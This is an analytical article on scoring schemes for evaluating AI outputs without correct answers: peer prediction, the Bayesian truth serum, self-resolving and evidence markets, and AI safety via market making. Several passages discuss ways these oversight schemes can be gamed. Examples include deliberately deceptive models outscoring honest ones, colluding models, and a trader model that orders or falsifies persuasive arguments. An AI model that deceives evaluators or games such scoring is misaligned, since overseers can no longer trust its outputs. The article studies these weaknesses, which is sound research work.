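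Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays a rater for how well her report predicts another rater's. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers contain a fault, and that a rater notices a fault in 70% of faulty answers and wrongly sees one in 10% of sound answers. If two raters, Asha and Ben, judge the same answer, the chance that Ben sees a fault is 48% if Asha sees one and 15% if she doesn't.

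Under simple matching, Asha should hide the fault, because Ben will report "sound" 52% of the time. Peer prediction instead converts her report into a forecast *p* of the chance that Ben reports a fault, 0.48 if she reports "fault" and 0.15 if she reports "sound". It then pays her

1 − (*x* − *p*)²

where *x* is 1 if Ben reports a fault and 0 if he doesn't. If Ben is honest, Asha's expected pay is highest when she is honest too:

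| What Asha saw | Pay for reporting "fault" | Pay for reporting "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| No fault | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The company has to know how common faults are and how often raters notice them, which Lehmann considers unrealistic in most applications. Honesty is also not the only stable strategy. Honest raters earn 0.85 on average in this example, but Asha and Ben would each earn 0.98 if they both reported "sound" every time without reading anything.

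In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than truthful ones. Workers paid a flat fee reported more truthfully. The setup favoured the flat fee, because the game made collusion unusually easy and honest reporting took no effort.

Raters can also earn too much without colluding. Suppose an answer cites an invented court case so confidently that almost everyone believes it. Asha and Ben honestly report "sound" and earn 0.98 each. Carol looks up the case and finds it doesn't exist, but she thinks the next rater has only a 5% chance of noticing. She expects to earn 0.77 for reporting the fault and 0.94 for reporting "sound". Unlike a trader in a replication market, she has no later result to prove her right, so peer prediction encourages her to report what she expects other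 evaluators to say.

### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward an informed minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrated the underlying idea with a puzzle when they presented *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* at ICLR in 2026. A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns four times, though most people say three. Someone who knows the answer can guess that others will say three, but people who say three are unlikely to predict that others will say four.

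The correct answer to a puzzle in a 1982 US college admissions test was "four", but the test's setters got it wrong. Suppose 30% of a group answers "four" and the other 70% answers "three", but the group predicted, on average, that only 15% would answer "four". The truth serum's main score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its predicted share, so "four" earns log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and "three" earns log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The correct answer scores higher although most people got it wrong. But if nobody in the group knew the answer, their predictions couldn't reveal it.

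There is little evidence that the scoring itself makes people honest. Most studies don't explain the formula to participants and only tell them that honest answers earn the most. In one study that Lehmann describes, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no money was at stake, and 47% when they were also told that honest answers earn the most. People who really had to pay gave 44%. This assurance may work whatever the formula is.

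### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction to score language models without any correct answers. Several models answer a question, and another model, which can be much smaller, acts as the predictor. It estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The score for the answer it read is

log P(other answer, after reading this one) − log P(other answer, before)

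If reading Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's from 2% to 8%, Alice scores the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. Empty answers score zero because they don't improve the prediction. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest, informative answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof relaxes this assumption if there are many models with varied beliefs, but neither proof rules out collusion.

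The training experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose accuracy had been lowered by training on 50,000 deceptive answers. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to answers with low ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. This preference training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge. That is impressive for a predictor with only 135 million parameters, but three of the four models that supplied the scored answers had no instruction to deceive, so most of the answers were honest.

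Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. When the models were 5 to 20 times the size of the AI judge, the judge's scores were worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the size of the predictor. They argue that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answers it is given, and a misleading one harms its prediction more.

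This advantage varied with the models used. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions. The highest figure came from a predictor larger than the models it scored.

The results are less encouraging for individual answers. This table shows how scores correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Parameters in the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
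|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A developer with a 7-billion-parameter model would do better to use it as an ordinary judge. Comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label explains little of the low correlations, although Qiu and colleagues attribute them to it. If the scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The choice of statistic also can't turn a positive relationship negative.

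Average scores correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80), biology (0.82) and physics (0.75), but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the correlation was negative (−0.56). A correct derivation probably helps to predict other derivations, including where they go wrong, whereas knowing one obscure fact is little help in predicting what another model will write. The method therefore seems least useful in the subjects where developers most lack correct answers.

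The mix of participants also matters. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four were deceptive. A predictor with 360 million parameters did better, but its results were mixed when three were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues recommend large and varied groups, which make collusion harder. But AI judges from different companies share many errors, so a group of models can be less varied than it looks. If the models have learned the same falsehood, one model's false answer will help predict the others'.

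### Markets that settle on a later forecast

If the true outcome is never known, a better-informed forecast might substitute for it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market based on this idea. Participants could predict, for example, whether a chatbot's reply breaks a content policy.

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state their own probability.
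2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average.
3. The last few traders receive a flat fee.
4. Each earlier trader earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one, and loses money for moving it away.

Suppose the forecast is 0.60 and Nora moves it to 0.75. If the final forecast is 0.90, she earns 0.9 × log(0.75/0.60) + 0.1 × log(0.25/0.40), which is 0.15. If it is 0.50, she loses 0.12.

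The final trader has seen everyone's forecast and has some information of her own, so she should know more than Nora did. With a flat fee, the last few traders have no incentive to mislead whoever follows them. Nora does have money at stake, but she can't move the final forecast far if enough people with new information trade after her.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and give a formula for how many later traders are enough. If 45 traders follow Nora and each one's private information is right 70% of the time, the formula guarantees that the final forecast she should expect is within one percentage point of her own belief. If their information is right 90% of the time, 11 traders are enough. These are upper limits, so fewer traders may be enough, but a company could end up paying flat fees to dozens of raters for each question.

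Karger and colleagues ran the closest experiment in 2021, testing a related method. According to Lehmann, they randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. People paid for predicting the forecasts of a proven expert team were more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy, and about as accurate as people paid according to the actual outcomes. The experts were also paid for being right, so the method still relied indirectly on outcomes.

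The proof for self-resolving markets also assumes that traders' information is independent given the truth. Shared bias breaks this assumption. Suppose five traders read the same misleading sentence in a reply, and each concludes from it that the reply is twice as likely to be acceptable as not. If the market starts at 0.50 and each trader treats the earlier forecasts as separate evidence, the odds double five times and the forecast reaches 0.97. Counted once, the sentence justifies a forecast of only 0.67, and the reply may still break the policy. The traders who pushed the forecast up all profit. This design pulls reports towards a later evaluator's opinion, which is close to the truth only if later evaluators have new information.

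### Markets that settle on test questions

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders supply the evidence that settles the bet. The main example is a market on which model is better at some task, such as answering tax questions. Traders can buy shares in a model, submit test questions with answers, or do both. An AI judge accepts or rejects each question. Once the market has collected a set number of accepted questions, the models' results on those questions decide which shares pay out.

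A useful question distinguishes between the models. A question's value is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right, or zero if they all fail. With four models, a question has a value of 3 if only one answers it correctly and zero if all four do.

Rewards for questions are highest when the market is least certain. Each useful question lowers a parameter, β, that sets how much is at stake in the market, and someone who submits a question without taking a side expects to earn

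(fall in β) × (−Σ *p* log *p*)

where the sum runs over the prices of the possible outcomes. If β falls by 1, the reward is 0.69 when two models are level at 0.50, and 0.33 when one of them is at 0.90.

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues prove that the operator's loss has a fixed limit and that honest betting pays best. They also prove that traders can gain almost nothing by withholding questions they already have, but this requires a strange way of settling the bet. Instead of paying out on the model with the higher score, the market holds a lottery in which that model has a better chance:

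chance that model *i* wins ∝ e^(score of *i* / τ)

The parameter τ has to be large if any trader holds many of the questions. Suppose the market needs 100 questions and one trader has ten of them. τ must be 1 to guarantee that withholding those ten can't change either model's chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. If model A then answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly and model B the other 40, A wins the lottery only 55% of the time. A's price should therefore stay near $0.55 even if everyone knows that A is better. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that the result becomes less sharp, and point out that the operator can still see from the test results which model did better. The useful product would then be the set of questions rather than the price.

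The proofs assume that traders already have their questions and don't fake them. A real trader with shares in A could write valid questions that favour A. The proofs also rely on the AI judge to reject questions that are wrong, irrelevant or repeated. Traders can stake money to dispute a decision, but the same judge decides the appeal, so its consistent mistakes could go uncorrected. Peer prediction can't easily replace the judge, because traders would approve questions that favoured their own bets.

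Of these designs, only this one settles on something other than opinion. It pulls prices towards performance on checkable questions, provided the judge admits fair ones. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues report no experiment, so their work doesn't show how traders would behave. The design also offers little help in judging outputs that raise few checkable questions, such as a letter of condolence.

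### Predicting a person's settled opinion

Outputs of that kind have to be judged by people's considered opinion. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training a model to predict that opinion. This model acts as the market maker, and a second model acts as a trader that tries to move the market maker's price.

Suppose the question is whether a piece of tax advice is sound. The market maker predicts an 80% chance that a particular person will end up saying yes. The trader looks for the argument that would move the person's opinion furthest from that prediction, and points out that the tax threshold changed in April. The market maker lowers its prediction to 20%. The exchange continues until the prediction stops changing. The person then reads the arguments and gives a verdict, and training rewards the market maker for predicting it. Developers eventually discard the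 trader and use the market maker to answer questions.

A stable prediction should mean that no further argument would change the person's mind. Hubinger adds that the trader must care only about its next move. If it planned ahead, it could release its arguments in a profitable order. For example, moving the prediction directly from 0.8 to 0.2 covers a distance of 0.6, but moving it to 0.3, back to 0.7 and then to 0.2 covers a total of 1.4.

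The target is explicitly a person's settled opinion, and Hubinger accepts that false arguments might persuade the person more than true ones. He proposes letting the trader question earlier versions of itself and inspect their workings, so that it earns a reward for exposing its own lies. A reply to the proposal objects that the trader will look for the most persuasive arguments rather than the most relevant. The person can also read only a limited number of arguments, so they may believe a simple mistake over a complicated truth. Giving people the facts and enough time to check them would help, but would make each training example expensive.

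Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version without a person, using two copies of the same model as market maker and trader. The market maker gave a judgement, its reasons and a probability, and the trader wrote an argument to shift that probability as far as possible. This repeated until the market maker had given ten judgements or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last judgements.

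The experiments tested 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and two kinds of moral judgement from a benchmark called ETHICS. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Models | Misconceptions | Dilemmas | Common sense | Everyday morality | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
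| Five from OpenAI | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Seven Qwen models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Four Llama models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(The paper gives −1.0 for OpenAI's models on justice, which appears to leave out GPT-4.1-nano.)

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. Changes ranged from a gain of 20 points for Qwen 14B on justice to a loss of 3.5 for Llama 8B on everyday morality. Stronger models often gained little. GPT-4.1, for example, improved by 2.5 points on misconceptions and lost 1.2 on common sense.

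These gains are hard to attribute to the market. The market maker had up to ten attempts, and a model that reconsidered its answer that often on its own might also have improved. The two copies presumably had the same gaps in knowledge, so the trader could expose careless reasoning more easily than a false belief they shared. Hubinger proposed training on the outcome of the exchange, but no one trained either copy this way, and neither had a stake in being right. Gho and colleagues also assumed good faith, although they had asked the trader to move the probability as far as it could, whether or not its arguments were true.

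This version involved no people and pulled answers towards the answer a model itself settled on. A test of Hubinger's proposal would have people judge questions with known answers before and after reading the trader's arguments, and check whether their final verdicts were more accurate than their first.
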